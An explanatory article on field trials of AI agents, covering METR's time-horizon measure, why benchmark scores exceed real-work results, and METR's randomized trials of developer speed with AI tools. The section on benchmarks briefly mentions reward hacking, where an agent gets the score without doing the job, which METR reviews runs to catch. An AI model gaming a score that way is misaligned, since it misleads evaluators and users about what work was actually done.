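# Field trials of AI agents and the gap between benchmark scores and working practice

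## What benchmarks measure and what field trials add

Field trials of AI agents measure how much the agents accomplish in real work. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a web browser or a text editor. It issues a command, receives the result and bases the next command on it, until it finishes or its budget runs out. Agents now score very highly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. They scored much lower in early studies of paid and professional work, and field trials are the main way to find out the size and causes of this gap.

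The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, a memory, a budget and a working loop. The same model can do better under one scaffold than under another, so a score reflects both the model and its scaffold. On a typical coding benchmark, the agent works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment where its mistakes can't harm anything outside. It gets some code and a written problem, and when it stops, a program runs tests and records a pass or a fail. This automatic grading is cheap and quick, though not foolproof. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has every agent attempt each task six times. People then review any run that looks like a reward hack, in which the agent gets the score without doing the job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the whole process takes at least one to two weeks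 per model.

Developers train agents in environments much like those used for benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the training procedure strengthens whatever behavior led to a high score. This works best where a program can compute the score. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures, most of them to do with programming and mathematics. It noted that both fields are natural targets for this training because answers are easy to check. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

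### The time horizon

A benchmark percentage means little to anyone who has not seen the tasks. In March 2025, METR proposed a more intuitive unit, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

To find it, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. (Where no reliable times exist, METR falls back on expert estimates or on times from its own quality checks.) The agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

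$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *a* and *b* are fitted to one agent's results. The chance of success is one half when *a* = *b* log *t*, so the 50% time horizon is $e^{a/b}$. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for a capable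 newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who knows the code well might need far less time.

Time horizons grew so fast that METR ran short of tasks long enough to measure them. In early 2026 the model with the longest measured horizon was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later, and METR estimated its horizon at about twelve hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the uncertainty range for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. When an agent passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. The set also had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for these were more often guessed than measured. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even an enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated,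 and from May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks than before and some more open-ended ones. Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

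Results on tasks that call for judgment were much weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On evaluation design, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 rate "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. A design can apparently score just above METR's bar and still not be useful to its staff.

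The new tasks reduce the saturation but create other problems. Human times for very long tasks are expensive to collect, and any error in them carries over into the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, while the horizons themselves were much less stable. If human times were systematically wrong by as much as people ordinarily differ from one another, a horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A nominal 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

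The curve above rests on the assumption that multiplying human time by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for the AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 added much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend in horizons is therefore firmer evidence than any single estimate, but it covers only tasks that METR could score. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on work that is hard to check will remain difficult to establish.

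### Two gaps

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of coding agents in its own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. A 50% horizon of a working week implies about the same success rate on tasks at least ten times as long. The comparison is rough, because different organizations chose the tasks and judged their length.

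Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger claim. At 80% success, Naam puts METR-style estimates at 33 times the horizon that OpenAI observed internally and 41 times Google's. Those estimates are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, rather than measured by METR. Critics have questioned the use of the index and raised the problem of impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of a company's tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80%. The ratios are too uncertain to rely on, but their direction agrees with OpenAI's report that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

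The benchmark-to-practice gap is the difference between what benchmark scores suggest and what a system achieves in real work. One possible cause is the narrower realism gap, the ways training or test environments differ from real conditions of use. For example, METR writes self-contained tasks with clear instructions so that they are fair to agents and to the people it times, whereas most jobs draw on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the code. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) notes that a simulated environment may also leave latency, the delay before a tool responds, out of the score. Training in such an environment would not reward an agent for choosing a faster tool. The paper proposes tests with redundant tools, misleading tool names and hidden usage fees to expose agents that choose tools carelessly.

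*RealClawBench* (2026) compares existing benchmarks with 76,155 sessions of people using OpenClaw, a software agent, and finds that many benchmarks have too few requests that depend on the user's own files and on the current state of the machine. The paper calls this a realism gap, but its measure also counts differences in the mix of task types, and it uses one population of developers as its standard.

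The mix of tasks in a benchmark is better treated as a separate cause of the gap, because a lifelike test environment can still contain the wrong jobs. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) sorted agent benchmarks by the fields of work and the skills they cover, and found that agent development is concentrated outside the areas where most labor and economic value lie. Part of the explanation is that benchmark makers often keep to tasks that are easy to grade, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They add that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmark.

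Weak grading can create a gap between benchmark scores and working practice even when the tasks are well chosen. A grading program checks only what its author thought to check, so it may pass work that a colleague would send back. METR found that agents scored substantially lower when it graded their work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

Field results also depend on the people using the agent. A worker may use it for jobs it does badly, or spend the time it saves on checking its output. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) looked at software engineering, clinical documentation and clinical decision support, and found that expectations before deployment consistently exceeded the benefits. It attributes the gap partly to the difficulty of fitting a tool into existing work, the effort of checking its output, and differences between users. A more realistic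 training environment would do little about most of these. A disappointing field result is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an agent's training environment was unrealistic.

### Two kinds of field study

Researchers run assisted trials to find out whether people get more done with AI. These trials compare people's work with AI to their work without it or with a different AI. Researchers run autonomous tests to find out whether a client or employer would accept work that an agent completes without human help.

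Assisted trials must account for differences between people who choose to use AI and people who do not. Those who choose it may already be quicker, or may save the AI for jobs that suit it. Either produces a selection effect, a bias that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. Researchers usually address this with random assignment, in which chance decides who gets the AI or which tasks a person may use it for. The people or tasks without it form the control group. With enough people or tasks, the two groups should be alike on average in everything except the AI, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI.

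A control group can also use an older AI. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed uplift of 1.8. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's speed or the value of their output. Here it measures the advantage of a new model over an older one, and people working without any AI might have done much worse than either group.

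Chance still affects the result of any single trial, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval. If they could repeat a study many times and compute an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In practice, the interval gives a range of answers that fit the data reasonably well. Suppose a trial finds that AI cuts working time by 20%, with an interval from a cut of 45% to an increase of 5%. Those data fit both a large benefit and a small loss. The interval reflects only the uncertainty that the analysts included in their calculation, so a trial with a strong selection effect can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

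Assisted trials usually measure the change in completion time, the percentage by which AI alters the time a task takes. A positive figure means the work took longer with AI, and a negative figure means it took less time. The best-known figure, from METR's 2025 trial with experienced developers, is +19%. The change in speed is a different number, since halving the time (−50%) doubles the speed. The 1.8-fold uplift in METR's pilot corresponds to a change in time of about −45%.

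Autonomous tests need no control group, because the standard is a professional's work or the judgment of whoever would have to use the result. In most of them, a person judges whether the work could be delivered without changes. The Remote Labor Index gives agents whole freelance projects, and its main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the paid professional's. Partial success counts for little under such a rule. When Epoch AI gave leading models some of its staff's regular tasks, the best two met 65% of the criteria on average, but Hong and colleagues write that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it. Hong repeated the exercise in November with the two models then leading Epoch's index, and neither met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2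 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Work of that quality may still save a colleague some time, but only an assisted trial would measure the time the colleague spends correcting it.

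## The 2025 randomized trial that found experienced developers slower

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did ordinary work on their own projects. METR randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report that the developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, though they thought it had saved them time.

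Earlier field experiments had counted output, such as lines of code or finished tasks. Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI may write longer code for the same job and people may split one task into several. METR had the developers define each task before anyone knew whether they could use AI on it, then measured how long the task took.

### The developers and their tasks

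All the developers contributed to open-source projects, whose code is public and open to changes from outsiders. METR found them through professional networks, online forums and the contributor lists of popular projects. From 51 interested people, it selected about 20 who knew their projects well and had the time, but several of those soon dropped out. METR also discarded the work of three participants, two because their projects had paused indefinitely and one for widespread cheating.

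The 16 developers who remained typically had more than ten years' experience as software engineers. On average, they had worked on their trial project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes) to it. The projects averaged about ten years in age and 1.1 million lines of code, and most had high standards for contributions. They included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and a long-established compiler for the programming language Haskell.

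Each developer gave METR a list of bug fixes, new features and other improvements that they wanted to make anyway, splitting larger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether they could use AI. The developers did the tasks in whatever order they liked, usually while recording their screens. They then submitted the code to the project, where another contributor typically reviewed it. They reported how long they had actively worked, including time spent on changes the reviewer asked for, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

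On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. On the other tasks, they could use ordinary search engines but not generative AI. METR gave them Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI autocomplete, a chat window and a built-in agent, and taught each developer the basics in a half-hour call. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were among the best then available.

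The developers finished 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. In about 16% of the recordings METR analyzed from tasks where AI was allowed, the developer used no AI model. The trial therefore measured the effect of having AI available, which may differ from the effect of using it on every task.

### How METR calculated the slowdown

On average, AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer than the rest. This simple comparison inflates the slowdown because random assignment put slightly harder tasks in the AI-allowed group. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

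METR corrected for it with a regression, a method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the total time spent on task *i*, $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, $\hat{T}_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the unexplained variation. METR fitted α, β and δ to the 246 tasks.

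The forecast serves as a measure of task difficulty. Developers made it before the coin flip, so the flip could not influence it. The forecasts did not have to be accurate on average, because a habit of underestimating every task would affect both groups alike.

The logarithm lets the model treat the effect of AI as a percentage, whatever the length of the task. Take two tasks with the same forecast, one with AI allowed and one without. The α and δ terms are the same for both, so their expected log times differ by β. A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so allowing AI multiplies the time by $e^{\beta}$:

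$$\text{change in completion time} = e^{\beta} - 1$$

A coefficient of 0.174 gives $e^{0.174} - 1 \approx 0.19$, or 19% more time. This conversion assumes that the unexplained variation is the same with and without AI. If AI occasionally made a task run extremely long, the ratio of average times would be higher than $e^{\beta}$.

To calculate the confidence interval, METR took β plus and minus 1.96 standard errors and converted both ends to percentages in the same way. METR (2026) gives the interval as +2% to +39%. This implies a standard error of about 0.08, so the estimate is a little more than two standard errors above zero. The data are hard to reconcile with a large time saving, but they are almost as consistent with a negligible slowdown as with one of more than a third.

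### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated a 20% cut. METR also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and they expected even larger savings. The table applies each figure to a task that takes 60 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Change in completion time | Time with AI allowed |
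|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | about 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | about 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | about 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterward | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | about 71 minutes |

On a task that takes 60 minutes without AI, a developer with average beliefs and average results would think AI had saved 12 minutes when it had actually added 11. The confidence interval for the true time with AI runs from about 61 to 83 minutes. Even the lower end is well above the 48 minutes the developer would believe the task had taken.

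The perception gap is therefore better established than the slowdown. If the true effect for these developers had been −20%, the measured coefficient would have been about five standard errors too high. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce an error that large, though a flaw in the trial could.

*Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025), an early analysis based partly on conversations with the researchers, describes the result as a 19% fall in productivity, but work done per hour fell by about 16%.

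METR described the projects and the experiment to the outside experts and offered most of them up to $50, and some up to $100, for an accurate forecast. It also told them that only a quarter of the developers had used Cursor before, based on an early figure. The true share was 44%. The experts expected large time savings even though they believed most of the developers were new to the tool.

The developers misjudged how much AI helped overall, but they were better at comparing tasks with one another. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 without. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most.

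The developers' estimate after the trial came from an exit survey that asked each of them for a single figure covering all their tasks. METR converted the answers from speed to time and gave more weight to people who had done more tasks. Such a general impression could easily confuse effort with time. Some developers found working with AI took less effort, while at least one noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that misjudged speed alone explains this, and think the developers must have got some real value from the tool.

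### Where the time went

To see how developers spent their time, METR had 128 screen recordings labeled at a resolution of about ten seconds. These came to 143 hours, or 29% of all the time developers worked. After removing recordings with technical faults, signs of cheating or large discrepancies with the reported times, METR had 74 recordings totaling 84 hours.

When allowed to use AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts, and were idle for a somewhat larger share of their time. On the 71-minute task above, reviewing, cleaning up and waiting would take about nine minutes.

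Those figures are shares of a longer total, so they understate the extra minutes. After adjusting for this, Newman found that testing and debugging took about as long with AI as without. Developers saved a moderate amount of time on research and coding, but lost more to prompting, waiting and reviewing. Newman suggests that waiting may also have broken their concentration, which would explain some of the idle time.

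Labelers worked through the shorter recordings first, so the labeled ones are not a representative sample. The researchers told Newman that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing. The labeled recordings show what developers did with AI on shorter tasks, but they cannot account for the full 19% slowdown.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, according to Becker and colleagues. Newman quotes an earlier figure of 39%. When developers rejected a suggestion, they either tried a new prompt or gave up and undid the changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before starting over without it.

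All of the developers had to modify the AI code they accepted at least sometimes, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three quarters said they read every line of it.

### Likely causes of the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other ten. They call this analysis speculative. Splitting 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few tasks in each, and among so many comparisons some will look important by chance.

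One of the five likely causes of the slowdown is the developers' optimism about AI. No one had to use it, so developers who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped. Most kept using it because they believed it helped. Their optimism would explain why the slowdown persisted, but something else must have made working with AI slow initially.

Unreliable AI output is the most direct possible explanation for the slowdown, since developers had to check and repair so much of it. The size and complexity of the projects probably made the output less reliable. Developers described the AI editing unrelated parts of a file or, in large changes, introducing as many errors as it fixed.

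The AI also lacked information that the developers had never written down. One developer explained that a particular line had to stay because an unusual case required it for compatibility with older versions. Someone who had worked on the project for years would know that, but the model had no access to this information, and the developer found it hard to explain in a prompt.

The developers' familiarity with the code is the remaining likely cause. For the second half of the tasks, METR had them rate in advance how much experience they had with that type of work and how much reference material they would need. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well and on those that required little reference material. AI was more useful on unfamiliar work. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code) for the first time, estimated that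 the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

Of these causes, the huge codebases and the unwritten knowledge are plausible examples of a realism gap. Familiarity instead makes the developer faster without making the AI any worse. The trial cannot show how much of the 19% slowdown came from each cause.

### Objections to the method

Critics have asked whether 16 people are enough. The trial randomized tasks rather than people, which gave it 246 observations. Each developer worked both with and without AI, so a naturally slow developer could not affect the result much. METR estimated that AI slowed down three quarters of the developers, so the average does not depend on one or two extreme cases.

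But 16 developers are still too few to tell us much about developers in general. METR's main confidence interval treats the tasks as independent, although tasks done by the same person may be alike. Two methods that allow for this gave similar intervals. A third, which repeatedly drew random sets of developers and then random tasks for each, gave a somewhat wider one. The lower end of the main interval is +2%, so a slightly wider interval could include zero.

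In *Are developers finally out of a job*, Recht (2025) objects to the confidence interval. The calculation assumes that the two groups differ only through random assignment and ordinary random variation. But the developers chose the order of their tasks, and doing one task can affect the next, for example by tiring the developer or giving them practice with a new tool. Recht also points out that the model assumes AI changes everyone's speed by the same factor, and concludes that this design cannot measure the effect precisely.

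The trial cannot fully rule out an effect from the order in which developers did their tasks. If they tended to save AI-allowed tasks for when they were tired, AI would look slower than it was. No one reported doing so, but METR did not see their whole working day and lists this among the explanations it considers unclear. METR also checked whether developers got faster with practice, and found a similar slowdown after excluding up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks each developer did.

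The assumption of a single factor is less damaging, because METR assigned AI at random and β therefore still estimates an average effect even if AI helped some people and hindered others. Recht would prefer to report only the average and spread of the times in each group, but that comparison produces the 34% figure, which makes AI look worse. METR also tried several other regressions, including one that allowed for fixed differences between developers, and got similar results.

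Recht also called on METR to release the times. They are now public, so anyone who doubts METR's regression can try another. Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, uses the times as an exercise for statistics students and suggests a hierarchical model, which can let each developer have a different normal speed and a different response to AI.

METR checked the developers' self-reported times against screen recordings. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% by reported time and 25% by recording length. The developers had misjudged their own speed, but that judgment required guessing how long a task would have taken under other conditions, which is harder than recording time while working.

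A further 27 tasks had not gone through review by the end of the trial, so METR assigned each one the average review time for its group. It then tested two extreme assumptions by adding an hour of review to the unreviewed tasks in one group and none to those in the other, then reversing the groups. The slowdown was 14% in one case and 23% in the other.

METR found AI use in three of 54 labeled recordings where AI was forbidden. Newman points out that using AI when it was forbidden, or ignoring it when it was allowed, would reduce the measured difference between the groups and could not by itself create a slowdown. Developers left 13 assigned tasks unfinished, split almost evenly between the two groups. Those who finished all their tasks still took 21% longer with AI.

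The developers also knew which tasks allowed AI, since there is no placebo for a coding assistant. They might have worked harder without AI to prove that they could beat it. Newman argues that this effect should have faded as the novelty wore off, but the slowdown did not fade. The developers might also have overused AI because they were in a study about it, and several said they sometimes did. Those who reported using AI as they normally would had a smaller slowdown, but Becker and colleagues did not consider the difference clear enough to draw a conclusion.

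Developers were paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to hurry. METR considered a bonus for each finished task but worried that people would cut corners or break the work into smaller pieces. The hourly rate was the same with and without AI, so it should affect the comparison only if it encouraged people to waste more time in one condition. That is possible, because people waiting for an AI to finish have an easy excuse to do something else.

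### Did AI lead to better or more thorough work?

The extra time would be less of a loss if developers got more done. They added 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast when AI was allowed, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and line counts vary greatly because programs can generate whole files automatically. The researchers told Newman that they noticed only a slight tendency toward more tests and comments with AI when they read through the work.

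Developers disagreed about whether AI had tempted them to do more than the task required. Those who said it had were slowed down less than the rest, but they should have been slowed down more if extra work explained the slowdown. Their answers may be unreliable, though, because developers badly misjudged AI's effect on their time.

The work might also have been worse with AI, leaving more to fix later. Changes after review took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance. METR saw no obvious difference in the quality of the code submitted, and these projects rarely accept work with serious flaws. But code that passes review can still vary in how well it is tested and how easy it is to maintain, so some of the extra time with AI may have gone into improvements that the trial did not measure.

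### Practice with AI tools

A more serious objection is that many of the developers were still learning to use Cursor. Nearly all had used tools like ChatGPT, most for tens or hundreds of hours, but more than half had never used Cursor before the trial. If working with a coding agent is a separate skill, the trial may have measured the time developers needed to learn it.

METR found little sign that inexperience with Cursor explained the slowdown, within the range of experience it could observe. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who had not. The slowdown was also not clearly smaller for developers with up to 50 hours of practice, including time during the trial. Switching editors does not seem to explain it either, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI.

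At first, only one participant was known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and AI cut that developer's time by roughly 25%, suggesting that more practice might help. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down. Combining the two results reduces the estimated time saving for highly experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero.

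Two people are too few to show whether long practice helps. Fifty hours is little more than a working week, so a lack of improvement up to that point does not rule out a benefit after several hundred. Even results from a larger group of experienced users would be hard to interpret. These users might gain from AI because they have learned to use it well, or because their skills without it have faded. People who already found AI useful would also be more likely to have practiced.

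Recruitment could have made heavy AI users even rarer in the trial, because someone who relies on AI might not want to give it up for half of their tasks. No one raised this concern while METR was recruiting, but one developer said afterward that it would make them unlikely to join another such study.

### Where the result applies

The developers knew their projects well, which limits how widely the result applies. METR chose them partly because earlier research tended to find larger gains among less experienced workers and paid less attention to experts. People who start a small project from scratch, or work on code they have never seen, could save a great deal of time with the same tools. Becker and colleagues say their findings are consistent with this, and they make no claim about most programmers or other kinds of work.

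The tasks were real work, but not quite typical even for these developers. They came from the shorter end of the usual range and excluded activities such as design discussions and code review. Better-defined tasks might help the AI, but they might help an expert just as much, so it is unclear which way this would shift the result. Because the work was divided into tasks before random assignment, developers also could not reorganize it around what AI does best.

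The 19% slowdown is a result about early-2025 tools. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) calls it a snapshot of AI capabilities in one specific setting. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025. In the labeled recordings, they mainly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with or without extended thinking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had access to some of the best models available then, so outdated models do not explain the slowdown, but all of these models came before GPT-5.

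The way the developers used the models is also out of date. Cursor typically generated no more than a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text) per request. Even then, running many attempts in parallel and choosing the best might have worked better. None of the developers had adopted newer agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which Newman notes had only just appeared. When METR repeated the experiment with later tools, its estimates suggested that the tools saved time, but too many developers and tasks were missing for METR to trust the size of the savings.

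## The follow-up trials and the difficulty of keeping a control group

In August 2025 METR began a second trial to find out how AI's effect on developers was changing as the tools improved. By the time it published the results the following February, it had lost confidence in the design. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it did a year earlier. But the trial couldn't measure how much, because too many developers now refused to work without AI.

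### The second trial

The procedure was much the same as in the first trial, but the sample was larger. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers across 143 repositories (a repository holds the files and history of a software project).

Ten of the 57 participants had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a more varied set of projects, some of them small, new or less mature. The median participant had ten years' experience. The size and complexity of the projects probably contributed to the slowdown in the first trial, so one might expect AI to help more in the newcomers' projects even if the tools had stayed the same.

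The tools also changed during 2025, as more open-source developers began using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a task while the developer does something else. In addition, METR cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

| Group | Change in completion time | Confidence interval | A 60-minute task with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | about 71 minutes (61 to 83) |
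| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | about 49 minutes (37 to 65) |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | about 58 minutes (51 to 65) |

The minus signs mean faster work. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread because a negative speedup would ordinarily be a slowdown. The returning developers were about 22% faster with AI.

Both of the new intervals include zero. The one for returning developers is very wide because there were only ten of them, and it runs from a saving of more than a third to a small loss. The new developers seem to have gained less, even though their projects were smaller and younger, but the gap between the two groups is only about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

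The change since the first trial is harder to attribute to chance. On the logarithmic scale METR uses for its estimates, +19% and −18% are about 0.37 apart. If the two results are independent, their intervals imply a standard error of about 0.16 for that difference, so the shift is a little over two standard errors. But the ten returning developers chose to come back, and they worked on different tasks for a third of their earlier pay. The shift may have come from better tools, practice with them, or a change in the people and tasks METR was able to observe.

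METR thought AI was now helping more, but it based this view largely on conversations with participants and described the trial data as only very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

A growing share of developers told METR that they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even when they could choose the tasks and METR paid them for their time. One participant from the first trial felt torn about returning because they wanted to help produce newer data but liked AI too much to give it up. The developers who did not take part were probably those who expected the most from AI, and the trial has no data on them.

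Developers who did join could still withhold tasks from the trial. In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of them said they were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. All ten take 10 hours without AI and 8 hours with it, so the true saving is 20%. The developer knows which four tasks suit AI and keeps them out of the trial, because a coin flip might rule out using AI on them. The remaining six take an hour each with or without AI, so the trial measures a saving of zero.

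The random assignment in this example works as intended, so the trial's estimate is right for the six tasks it includes, but it is wrong for the developer's work as a whole. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would only narrow the interval around zero. If the developer withheld only two of the four tasks, the measured saving would be 12.5%, because eight hours of work would take seven.

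The same arithmetic works for any mix of tasks:

$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = (1 - m)\,\Delta_{\text{in}} + m\,\Delta_{\text{out}}$$

*m* is the share of the work that is missing from the trial, measured by the hours it would take without AI. $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ is the change in completion time on the tasks in the trial, and $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ is the change on the missing tasks. In the example, *m* is 0.4, $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ is zero and $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ is −50%, so the overall change is −20%.

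METR's figure for new developers, −4%, estimates $\Delta_{\text{in}}$. If the missing tasks made up a tenth of these developers' work and AI halved the time they took, the overall change would be about −9%. If they made up a third, it would be about −19%. The trial doesn't show which is closer, because nobody timed the missing tasks. The survey doesn't measure the missing share, *m*, either. Its 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, whether one in twenty or half.

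The size of the bias also depends on how well developers can predict where AI will help. They withheld tasks on which they *expected* a large saving, which biases the result only if they could tell, at least roughly, which tasks would benefit more. In the first trial their expectations were far too high on average, but AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most, so their predictions had some value. The withheld tasks probably had larger savings than the others, though perhaps not as large as the developers believed, and no one tested the claim about two hours and 20.

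METR thinks that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, and that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit to these developers. That is reasonable as far as selection goes, because the missing developers and tasks are those for which AI seems most useful. The estimate as a whole is less certain to be a lower bound, because chance or some of the trial's other faults could have made the measured saving too large. The missing developers are also the heaviest users of AI, whose speed matters most for forecasting how fast AI research will go.

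### Lower pay, unfinished tasks and agents running in parallel

Lower pay probably made the selection worse. For the developer who expected a task to take 20 hours without AI and two with it, being randomly assigned to work without AI meant 18 extra hours of work. METR would have paid $2,700 for those hours at the old rate and paid $900 at the new one. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes that rising expectations of AI were the main reason for the selection and that lower pay also contributed. Both changed between the trials, so the data cannot separate their effects.

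Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR considered this less serious than the missing people and tasks. But abandoning tasks after the coin flip can make the two groups of remaining tasks no longer comparable, whereas withholding tasks before the flip does not.

Suppose AI has no effect, and each condition contains five one-hour tasks and five three-hour tasks. The average is two hours in both. If developers abandon two of the three-hour tasks in the condition without AI, the average there falls to 1.75 hours, and AI seems to make tasks take 14% longer. METR's adjustment for forecast times can correct for this when the developer knew in advance that the abandoned tasks were long, but not when the tasks proved harder than expected.

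Agents also made time difficult to record. Several developers said they would start an agent on one task and work on something unrelated until it finished. With an agent, a task that takes 50 minutes by hand might need 10 minutes of writing instructions, 40 minutes of the agent running, and 10 minutes of checking the result. The task takes 20% longer than by hand if the trial counts the full hour, but 60% less time if it counts only the 20 minutes that needed the developer's attention. The lower figure is more accurate if the developer did useful work during the wait, but it leaves out any time lost switching between tasks. If some developers report the full hour and others report 20 minutes, the trial has no consistent measure of time.

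This was a much smaller problem in early 2025, when developers spent only about 4% of their time waiting for AI. Better agents can therefore make this kind of trial less accurate even if everyone agrees to take part.

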